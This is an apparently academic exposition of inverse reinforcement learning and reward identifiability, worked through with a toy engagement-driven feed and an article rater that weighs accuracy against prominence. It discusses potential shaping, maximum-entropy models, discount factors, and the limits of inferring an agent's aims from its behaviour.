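The original rewards, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 2, satisfy this condition. So do x = 1, y = 18 and z = 0, which describe a feed that rewards provocation and gains nothing from hooked users. Setting all three to zero also works, since every policy is then optimal.

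Ng and Russell chose among the solutions with a linear program that finds the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards depend only on the state and must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin in this example comes from assigning 1 to hooked users and −1 to calm users. The −1 comes entirely from the criterion for choosing a solution, since the feed's behaviour contains no evidence that calm users have a negative reward.

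### The maximum-entropy variant

The maximum-entropy version adds a noise model. In each state, the ranker shows list a with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

This resembles the first draw in the Plackett–Luce model, with long-run values in place of scores. The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all the lists available in that state.

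Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent gets a bonus for random choices, measured by their entropy. Econometricians instead assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that its reward includes Gumbel-distributed terms that observers can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions produce the same behaviour, so observers cannot tell them apart. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. The econometric version is also more natural for a deterministic feed.

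In the example, suppose the feed has only one list for hooked users. Provoking is still worth 18, and informing is now worth 17.7, because the bonus raises the value of having a choice at the next step. The feed then provokes calm users 57.5 percent of the time. An outsider who knew the size of the noise could infer from this percentage that the two long-run values differ by 0.3, but not how much of that difference comes from immediate rewards.

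Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains unknown. Take any policy that gives every list a positive probability, and let v assign an arbitrary number to each state. With the noise scale set to 1, exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its state values:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

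With n states and k lists, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values v. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make v constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted. In the example, such a method would give the result that provoking earns 0.3 more than informing, when it actually earns 1 less.

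### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described the same freedom in 1999 as a way to alter a reward without altering the best policy. They choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why behaviour stays the same, add up the extra terms along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

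Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the total for every plan that starts in the same state by the same amount, so the best plan is still the best. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends this to the maximum-entropy model, where the probabilities of all the actions also stay the same. Combined with the formula from Cao and colleagues, this result implies that rewards that produce the same maximum-entropy policy in a given environment differ only by shaping.

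For the feed, let Φ be 10 for a calm user and 20 for a hooked one. The reward for informing changes from 1 to 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, the reward for provoking from 0 to 0 + 18 − 10 = 8, and the reward from a hooked user from 2 to 2 + 18 − 20 = 0. A feed that receives 8 once for hooking a user and nothing otherwise therefore behaves just like the original.

At γ = 0, the shaped reward is R − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from every list in a given state. For a search engine that handles each query separately, the state is the query, so shaping can't change which list has the highest reward for that query. When γ is positive, the shaping term also depends on the next state, and therefore on the list. Shaping can then reverse which list has the higher immediate reward, as it did when the rewards for informing and provoking changed from 1 and 0 to 0 and 8.

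The effect of a redesign depends on what the reward of 8 is for. If the feed earns the reward for moving the user from calm to hooked, the reward disappears after the redesign. The shaped reward for provoking becomes 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, against 0 for informing, so the feed informs, as the original planner does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind preserves the best policy in every environment. If the feed earns the 8 for showing the provocative list, it will keep provoking. An outsider couldn't have distinguished the two cases before the redesign, because showing the list and hooking the user always happened together.

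### Recovering the reward from two environments

The ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to imitate behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers fitted a model of travellers' preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Using the model to recommend routes improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But predicting how a feed would respond to a redesign requires identifying the right reward among those that fit the observed behaviour.

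Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of observations can be enough. Suppose two maximum-entropy agents have the same reward but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. The outsider knows both agents' policies, discount factors and transition probabilities, as well as the noise scale. Then at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant, provided that the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂, satisfy

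w₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected w₁ of the next state) = w₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected w₂ of the next state)

for every state and every list, at least one of them must be constant. The subscripts mark the two environments, each with its own discount factor and transition probabilities. The condition ensures that no change of state values, other than adding a constant, could alter the inferred reward identically in both.

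The feed before and after the redesign meets this condition. After the redesign, both lists lead to the same state, so the noisy planner's choice depends only on immediate rewards, and it provokes 26.9 percent of the time. The log odds of provoking are log(0.269/0.731) = −1, so provoking earns 1 less than informing. Before the redesign, the log odds were 0.3. The future benefit of provoking must account for the difference of 1.3, so a hooked user is worth 1.3/0.9, or about 1.45, more than a calm one. By the formula for R, a hooked user then earns 1 more per step than the informative list. The outsider has recovered the rewards 1, 0 and 2, except for a constant added to all three.

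A change in the discount factor works too. With the same rewards and γ = 0, the feed would provoke 26.9 percent of the time even without the redesign, because it would ignore the value of hooking users. But the condition fails if, within each environment, every list has the same effect on the user, because the lists then give no information about the value of future states.

Some environments are also more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one leaves strictly more rewards possible than the other, and a reward learned only in that grid world can fail in the other. Cao and colleagues warn that when a pair of environments barely meets the condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in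 the reward.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if a problem ends at a known time with a known final reward, and the reward function stays the same until then, one agent's changing behaviour can reveal that function up to a constant. The available actions must be able to reach every state and vary enough in how much time they lead the agent to spend in each one. If a feed's users' subscriptions all ended on a known date, hooking those users would become less valuable as the date approached.

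All of these results require the agent to re-optimize for each environment or date. Outsiders rarely control a platform's environment, although Amin and Singh have shown what an experimenter who does can learn. Even the transition probabilities are hard to estimate from outside, because the feed can hook each user only once. An outsider would have to follow many users and recognize when each became hooked.

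### Fixing one reward in each state

Econometricians usually work with a single environment and make an assumption about the rewards instead. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that if an investigator knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the noise distribution and the reward for one action in every state, the observed policy determines all the other rewards.

Kang gives the proof for the maximum-entropy model. With the known action a* in each state, the state values satisfy

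V(s) = R(s, a*) + γ × (expected V after a*) − log π(a* | s)

which has exactly one solution. Suppose an outsider knows that informing earns 1 and that a hooked user earns 2 per step. The feed informs calm users 42.5 percent of the time, so the value of a calm user is 1 + 0.9V + 0.855, which gives V = 18.55. A hooked user is worth 20. Provoking must then earn log 0.575 + 18.55 − 0.9 × 20, which is 0, the correct answer.

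When investigators don't know a reward for each state, they often set the reference rewards to zero. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, because the model can still fit any behaviour. In the example, setting the rewards for informing and for a hooked user to zero gives provoking a reward of 8, the shaped reward from before, and fits the observed 57.5 percent exactly. But if the investigator treats the 8 as a reward for showing the list, the model predicts that the feed will provoke more than 99.9 percent of the time after the redesign, when the correct figure is 26.9 percent. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that predictions about changed circumstances generally depend on the choice of reference rewards.

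Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, is designed to separate reward from potential using the data. Kang finds that this works only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the data cover a suitably connected set of states and the training reaches its exact optimum. Real users don't react deterministically, and a good fit doesn't confirm that the reward depends on the state alone. For example, a state-only reward can reproduce the feed's 57.5 percent if it is higher for hooked users than for calm ones, but it predicts 50 percent after the redesign, because both lists then lead to the same state.

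### How much data the reward requires

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly reward estimates improve with more data when the reward is a weighted sum of known features (*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For problems with a fixed number of steps, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed sequences, so four times as much data halves the typical error. When the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The bound still holds if no reward of the assumed form explains the behaviour, but the estimates then approach the best-fitting weights, which may not describe the agent's actual objective.

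Differences that barely affect behaviour add little to the error measure, and the main result assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour at least slightly. The calm/hooked feed, which has no deadline, violates this assumption if it has separate weights for provocative lists and hooked users. Adding 9 to the reward for provoking and subtracting 1 from the reward per hooked step leaves the ranker's behaviour the same, so the outsider cannot detect the change, however many users they observe.

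*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates the policy, then uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit it. This gives the estimate a definite target, but that target is chosen by convention and may not be the agent's actual reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tries to shrink the set of rewards consistent with observed behaviour by combining evidence from several imperfect agents. Each agent has a stated limit on how far its behaviour falls short of optimal, which gives a linear constraint on the reward. Adding an agent never enlarges the set of rewards that satisfy every constraint, and the paper characterizes exactly when it shrinks the set. Several test versions of a feed could serve as these agents if they shared a reward and an outsider knew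 how well each one performed.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a learner that can create different environments for the agent it observes. The learner aims only for strategic identifiability, a weaker property than exact recovery of the reward.

### When the discount factor is unknown

The recovery results so far assume that the outsider knows how much the ranker discounts the future. Abbring and Daljord explain that choices alone can't reveal this, because for any discount factor between 0 and 1 there are rewards that fit the same behaviour. The short-sighted ranker with rewards of 17.2 and 18 is the case where the discount factor γ is 0. Without further restrictions, the sequential model fits any choice data, whereas the claim that a ranker sorts by fixed scores rules out cycles. Researchers usually set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95.

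To estimate the discount factor γ, researchers look for something that changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward. Studies of green technology, for example, have used rules that change what a household will pay later but not what it pays now. In the feed example, suppose some calm users can never become hooked but earn the feed the same immediate rewards as other calm users. The feed provokes ordinary calm users 57.5 percent of the time and the immune ones 26.9 percent of the time. If the outsider also knows that informing earns 1 and a hooked user earns 2 per step, only γ = 0.9 fits both percentages.

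Abbring and Daljord prove that one such comparison generally leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, if values very close to 1 are excluded. In some classes of problem, such as choosing when to stop, it leaves only one. A model with such a restriction can fail to fit the data, so it is testable, unlike the unrestricted model. These results all rely on a known noise distribution. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the distribution can take almost any shape, every discount factor remains possible.

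Some agents do not discount by a constant factor per step. People often give extra weight to the present, and models of this behaviour have two discount parameters. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying both requires at least two comparisons of this kind. A ranker could also use a fixed planning window, counting everything within it equally and ignoring everything after it.

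Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show why these cases are harder. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. The agent gives these three steps weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercising has a weight of 1 and its benefit a weight of 1/2, so continuing is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A "resolute" agent joins and exercises as planned. A "naïve" agent joins and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three would behave the same. An investigator therefore has to know which type the agent is as well as how it discounts.

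Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naïve and sophisticated agents with maximum-entropy-style noise identifies the reward only up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. They also consider using the inferred reward to predict how an agent would behave under a different discount function. Suppose the old and new functions give the next step different weights relative to the current one. Then, in nearly any environment where every sequence eventually ends, each reward has an alternative that explains the observed behaviour equally well but predicts different behaviour under the new function. Skalse and colleagues have made similar comparisons for other kinds of data.

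The calm/hooked feed never ends, but it has the same problem. The original rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and the shaped rewards of 0, 8 and 0 lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.9. If the operator became less patient and γ fell to 0.4, informing would be worth 1.67 and provoking 1.33 under the original rewards, so the feed would inform. Under the shaped rewards, informing would be worth 3.2 and provoking 8, so the feed would provoke.

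## When rival objectives produce the same rankings

The feed that hooks calm users behaves the same whether its rewards are 1, 0 and 2 or 0, 8 and 0, and every other method has also left more than one objective that fits the rankings. This can happen for at least five reasons. The objectives may be the same rule written differently, or they may differ in a way that sorting hides. Two features may rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which one the system rewards. The investigator's data may lack the feature that matters. The system may also optimize one objective so poorly that it seems to optimize another. The reason determines whether better data would help. The ambiguity may be harmless, depending on what the objective will be used for.

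### One rule, several descriptions

Ranking articles by accuracy times prominence gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the two features' logarithms, as long as both features are positive. This is because the sum is the logarithm of the product, and larger numbers have larger logarithms. For article A, with accuracy 9 and prominence 8, the product is 72 and the sum of the natural logarithms is 4.28, which is the natural logarithm of 72. One analyst might report that accuracy is worth more at a prominent outlet and another that the two features contribute separately, and both reports would be consistent with every ranking.

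Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ranking unchanged if the ranker knows every item's score. It can change the ranking when the ranker is unsure of the scores and sorts by expected score. For example, if the score is accuracy, an article known to have an accuracy of 6 ranks above one that is equally likely to have an accuracy of 2 or 9, which averages 5.5. Squaring the accuracies reverses the order, because the uncertain article then averages 42.5 and the other scores 36.

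### What sorting hides

The article rater's sorted list has the highest total of score times attention for any attention weights that decrease from top to bottom, because swapping two articles that are out of order always raises the total. This is the rearrangement inequality. A ranker that puts nearly all the weight on first place therefore produces the same lists as one that weights all places almost equally, so the weights can't be inferred from any number of sorted lists.

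The attention weights affect which list is best when a constraint rules out the list sorted by score. For example, a feed might not be allowed to put an airline's advertisement directly below a report of a plane crash. Suppose the report scores 3, the advertisement 2 and a recipe 1. With attention weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the best permitted list is report, recipe, advertisement, which totals 4.0. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, it is advertisement, report, recipe, which totals 4.8.

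Models trained with different losses can also produce the same ranking when posts are sorted by score. Take two posts that users click independently, one 30 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A model that minimizes squared error learns scores of 0.3 and 0.1. A model that fits Bradley–Terry probabilities to the cases where a user clicked exactly one of the posts learns scores that differ by 1.35. That gap is the natural logarithm of 27/7, because users click only the first post 27 percent of the time and only the second 7 percent. Both models rank the first post higher. They agree because each model can assign any score to each post. When a simple formula constrains the scores, different losses can lead to different orders, as they did when regression put article G above F.

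### Features that move together and features nobody measured

If an article's prominence is always half its accuracy, a rater might see three articles with accuracy and prominence values of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3). Ranking them by accuracy alone or by prominence alone gives the same order. So does ranking them by accuracy minus prominence, which gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. This last rule penalizes prominence but still puts the most prominent article first. An investigator who allows negative weights therefore can't tell from such rankings whether the rater likes or dislikes prominence.

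Anyone who has measured both accuracy and prominence can see that they are correlated, and an experimenter could add articles for which they aren't. But an investigator who has recorded only accuracy can mistake a rater that scores articles by prominence for one that scores them by accuracy, and nothing in the data would suggest prominence as an alternative.

### Aim and competence

A rater that places a false article from a famous outlet above a true one from an obscure outlet may care little about accuracy. It may also care a great deal and have misjudged the article. To see how these explanations trade off, let the rater's estimate of accuracy lean on the outlet's reputation by some amount b between 0 and 1:

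estimated accuracy = (1 − b) × accuracy + b × prominence

The rater gives this estimate a weight of w and gives prominence the rest. Its score is then

w(1 − b) × accuracy + [1 − w(1 − b)] × prominence

The lists depend only on the product w(1 − b). A product of 0.4 could come from a competent rater that gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 (b = 0), or from one that rewards only accuracy but bases 60 percent of its accuracy estimate on reputation (w = 1, b = 0.6). These two raters agree on every article, whatever its accuracy and prominence. Testing them on articles with combinations of the two that never occur naturally therefore wouldn't tell them apart, even though it would separate the effects of accuracy and prominence.

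### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can never separate an agent's aim from its competence. They model an agent as a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and so contains all the agent's skill and biases. They assume the investigator knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further observation could help.

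Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner could ignore its reward and always do what the agent was seen to do. It would return the same lists whether the reward was for accuracy, prominence or spelling mistakes. The investigator therefore has to assume something about the planner or the reward. An obvious option is to favour the simplest planner-reward pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can specify the pair.

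But some very short programs specify useless pairs. One pair combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for the agent's actual action and 0 for any other. A third reverses the signs in that pair, so the planner minimises immediate reward and the agent's actual action gets −1. Given a description of the behaviour, a few lines of code can build any of the three. No pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. All three are therefore close to the minimum length. This conclusion assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to give any chosen pair a one-character name.

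A sensible pairing of objective and sorting rule also produces the same rankings when both are reversed. "Reward accuracy and put the highest reward first" describes the same lists as "reward inaccuracy and put the lowest reward first", at almost the same length. A preference for simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish a system that rewards accuracy and sorts correctly from one that rewards inaccuracy and sorts backwards.

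The last premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the pair most people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. A reasonable account of a person has to state the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can shift with the order of the questions, so a reasonable account seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't. No one has found a simple procedure for producing such an account, despite a long search.

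These points fall short of a proof. A reasonable pair may be long because the behaviour is complicated, and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. Similar reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since a "law" that lists every event fits the evidence. The sign reversal is harder to answer, because even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, its mirror image would be about as short. An investigator can rule out the mirror image with a small assumption, that the agent doesn't systematically defeat itself. But this is an assumption about the planner, which is what an investigator needs according to the argument.

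Choosing the simplest objective that fits a ranker's output may single one out for the wrong reason. "Sort by prominence" would be chosen over "reward accuracy and estimate it from prominence" because it is shorter. But engineers who want accurate articles and can't measure accuracy might well build the longer version.

Physicists don't need to choose between theories that make identical predictions, because either will work for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the relative probability of the two theories. With preferences, the choice can matter because people may want to act on them. A machine built to satisfy one of two rival sets of preferences could behave very differently from a machine built to satisfy the other.

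### Assumptions that separate aim from competence

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that fill this gap "normative". People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that agents make random mistakes and make serious ones less often. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. A rater that always trusts famous outlets looks like one that rewards fame. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead wrote specific biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. For the article rater, the investigator needs to know the size of the bias as well as its kind, because the lists determine only the product w(1 − b). If the operator published the rater's accuracy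 estimates and prominence made up 60 percent of them, b would be 0.6, and a product of 0.4 would imply that w = 1.

Another possibility is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

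An investigator might also read the agent's code. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win, and in this hand the two aims are exact opposites. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, she wants him to win. Reading the code reveals her aim only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A ranker's code might contain a variable called "accuracy" that engineers compute from the outlet's prominence, and reading it would leave the original question open.

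### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a test for whether an ambiguity matters. They treat a source of data as a function f, which turns each possible reward R into the data that it would generate given unlimited observation. Rewards that generate the same data form a class, and that source can never separate the members of a class. A use of the reward is another function, g, which turns the reward into the answer that somebody needs. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

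f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same test applies to combinations of aim and bias. Suppose the data are the published lists of the two raters with w(1 − b) = 0.4. The ambiguity doesn't matter to an editor who wants to know where a revised article would rank, because both raters would rank it the same. It does matter to the operator, who is deciding whether to pay for better fact-checking. If fact-checking reduced b to zero, the rater with w = 1 would rank purely by accuracy, while the rater with w = 0.4, whose b is already zero, would rank as before.

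Anything an analyst computes from f is at least as ambiguous as f, so no statistic calculated from sorted lists can recover the attention weights. But Skalse and colleagues show that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can separate some rewards that the other can't. An analyst can get w(1 − b) from the rater's lists and b from its accuracy estimates, and can then calculate w unless b is 1.

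Skalse and colleagues find that most common kinds of data are good enough to identify the best policy in an unchanged environment, but error-free comparisons are an exception.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

Consider a judge who compares short sequences of events by their total reward and makes Bradley–Terry errors of a known size. One possible comparison is between a single step with reward R and an empty sequence, which has a reward of zero. If the judge prefers the step with probability P, then, with the noise scale set to 1,

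R = log(P / (1 − P))

Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step. A judge who never errs, by contrast, reveals only whether each reward is above or below zero and which of two rewards is larger. For the same reason, reversals made it possible to distinguish the article raters.

Error-free comparisons can still reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the judge compares sums of rewards. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the better action once is worth as much as taking the other twice in a row. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their common scale unknown. In another of their examples, only one step earns a reward, and any positive reward for that step fits the comparisons.

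Choices between gambles can also help distinguish rival objectives. For example, a choice between an article with an accuracy of 6 and an even chance of getting one with an accuracy of 2 or 9 would show whether the rater's score was accuracy or its square. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles over complete sequences leave open only the reward's scale, some forms of potential shaping and the rewards of steps that can't occur. Rankings of known items involve no gambles, so they may be too weak a basis for decisions with uncertain results.

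The advantage of noisy data depends on knowing the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal sizes this way.

### Using a reward in a changed environment

In any one environment, a reward affects behaviour only through its average over what might happen next. Suppose half of the users who see a post like it and the other half reply. If a feed's reward is 1 for a like and 1 for a reply, the expected reward for showing the post is 1. It is also 1 if the rewards are 46 for a like and −44 for a reply, or −54 for a like and 56 for a reply. If a redesign raises the share of likes to 60 percent, the three expected rewards become 1, 10 and −10.

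Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the two environments have different probabilities. For any true reward and any target value, some other reward has the same average as the true one in the old environment and averages the target value in the new one. The rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations, one for each environment. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other. Learning a reward in the old environment can therefore leave its average in the new one completely unconstrained.

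The theorem applies only if the reward can depend on what happens next. If it depends only on the state and the action, the feed earns 1 for showing the post in both environments, and the problem disappears. Cao and colleagues made that assumption when they showed how to recover rewards from two environments. The assumption would not suit X's scoring function, which weights users' reactions. Even under it, some rewards are still unsafe to transfer because potential shaping remains, as with the feed that earned 8 for showing provocative lists.

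The theorem also puts no limit on the size of rewards. If the redesign raised the share of likes only to 51 percent, an average of 10 would require weights of 451 and −449. An investigator who knew that both weights were between −10 and 10 could conclude that the new average was between 0.82 and 1.18. The theorem shows that no guarantee is possible without such knowledge, but it does not show how badly a typical learned reward would do.

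Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that put all policies in the same order, to 1. They find that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, each class of rewards that fit the old behaviour contains some that are nearly 1 apart. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The distance doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so extreme weights such as 451 and −449 count the same as moderate ones in the same proportion.

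### When the model of behaviour is wrong

These results assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate also work out which mistakes about this are harmless. An investigator who assumes the "Boltzmann-rational" model, in which the agent makes Bradley–Terry errors about long-run values, can still find the best actions if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This is close to Manski's condition for fitting weights without a known noise distribution. To put all policies in the right order, the investigator has to be right about everything except the size of the noise.

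The rater with uneven noise is an example. An investigator who assumed its noise was uniform would have correctly identified which article the rater favoured in each pair but misidentified what it rewarded.

If the investigator wants the full order of policies, the maximum-entropy model is also robust only to a wrong noise scale. A model in which the agent never errs is not robust to any mistake. None of the three models is robust to wrong transition probabilities, and none is robust to a wrong discount factor unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

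Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three models is robust to small disturbances in behaviour. For example, if two articles' scores differ by 0.01, a rater whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model places the better one first 50.25 percent of the time. A slight bias that reduced this to 49.75 percent would make the investigator infer the opposite preference. This reversal matters little when the articles are almost equal in value, but it counts as a full error on a scale that ignores the size of rewards. Experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, suggest that better models still help in practice. Wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models led to smaller ones.

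### Which article raters can be treated as one

Of any two ordinary articles, the more accurate comes from the more prominent outlet, so error-free lists can't distinguish the accuracy rater from the prominence rater. A third rater, which rewards accuracy but judges it entirely by the outlet's prominence (w = 1, b = 1), produces the same lists. The table shows how the three would answer different questions.

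| Question | Rewards accuracy, judges it correctly | Rewards prominence | Rewards accuracy, judges it by prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what order do A, B and C appear? | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Where does B rank if its accuracy rises from 6 to 10? | First | Second | Second |
| Which ranks higher, an accurate article from an obscure outlet (9, 2) or a careless one from a famous outlet (3, 8)? | Accurate one | Careless one | Careless one |
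| Which of those two ranks higher once the operator supplies correct accuracy figures? | Accurate one | Careless one | Accurate one |

Someone who only wants to forecast the next ordinary list can treat all three raters as one. So can a reader who uses the list to find accurate articles, because all three rank the most accurate article first. The editor of article B has to know whether the rater responds to accuracy, but doesn't need to tell the last two raters apart, because paying for a revision would be a waste with either. The operator does need to tell them apart, because correct accuracy figures would fix one and make no difference to the other. A regulator who asks whether the system rewards accurate reporting has to distinguish the accuracy rater from the other two, and has to distinguish those two from each other if the remedy depends on why inaccurate articles rank highly.

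Even the forecast is reliable only while the mix of ordinary articles stays the same. If small outlets came to believe that the rater rewarded accuracy, they might hire fact-checkers, and accurate articles from obscure outlets would become common. The accuracy rater would move those articles up and the other two would not, so a forecaster who had never needed to know which rater was in use would start making mistakes.

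## Choosing inputs that separate rival objectives

The accuracy rater and the prominence rater put ordinary articles in the same order when neither makes mistakes, so more lists of ordinary articles cannot distinguish them. An observation changes the odds between two objectives only if it is more likely under one than the other, so the outsider needs a probe on which the raters disagree. Probes can take a lot of resources, and many are as uninformative as ordinary articles, so the outsider needs to choose them carefully.

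### Two probes for the article rater

Suppose an outsider can submit articles to the rater and assumes it uses a weighted average of accuracy and prominence, with an unknown weight w on accuracy. The outsider submits one article with an accuracy of 8 and a prominence of 3, and another with an accuracy of 5 and a prominence of 7. The first article scores 3 + 5w and the second scores 7 − 2w. If the rater ranks the first article higher, w must be greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

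The outsider then submits (6, 8) and (9, 1), which score 8 − 2w and 1 + 8w. If (6, 8) comes first, w must be less than 0.7. Combined with the previous answer, this puts w between about 0.57 and 0.70, whereas the list A, B, C allowed any value from 0 to 1.

Every pair that trades accuracy against prominence has such a threshold, so the outsider can pick a threshold and write articles to match it. Whole-number features allow 63 thresholds, which divide the range into 64 intervals. The outsider can find the interval that contains w in six comparisons by testing the middle threshold (1/2) first, then the middle one of those that remain each time. The intervals range in width from about 0.003 near w = 0.47 to 0.09 at either end.

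### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

For agents that plan ahead, a probe can be a whole environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an investigator who can observe the same agent in several environments, and distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Under "representational unidentifiability", two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish them. Under "experimental unidentifiability", they lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another.

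In Amin and Singh's model, the agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes the best plan, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that if two sets of rewards still differ after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, agents with those rewards will behave differently in some environment.

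An agent with the same reward in every state could behave exactly like an agent with some other reward, so Amin and Singh only require a method to succeed when the reward varies between states.

Representational ambiguity is this limited only because the reward depends on the state alone. If the reward could also depend on the transition between states, potential shaping would be another source of representational ambiguity, as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

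### A binary search for rewards

Amin and Singh's strongest result applies when an experimenter can set any transition probabilities among d states. Their method has two stages and needs only two actions.

The first stage finds the most and least rewarding states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays, its current state earns at least as much as the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the candidates for the best state, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find it. The same procedure finds the worst state.

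The second stage measures every other state against these two, which become dead ends. In state s, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, then

α × R_min + (1 − α) × R_max ≥ R(s)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. The experimenter raises α after a gamble and lowers it after a refusal, halving the possible range each time.

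Suppose the worst state earns 0 per step, the best earns 10 and state s earns 4. At α = 0.5, the gamble is worth 5 per step, so the agent takes it. At α = 0.75 it is worth 2.5, and at α = 0.625 it is worth 3.75, so the agent stays both times. After these three environments, the experimenter knows that the reward of s is between 37.5 and 50 percent of the way from the worst state's reward to the best's.

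Each state can have its own α, so these searches also run in parallel. The total number of environments is of order log(d/ε), where ε is the largest acceptable error when the rewards run from 0 to 1. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.01, the method uses ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to measure the rest.

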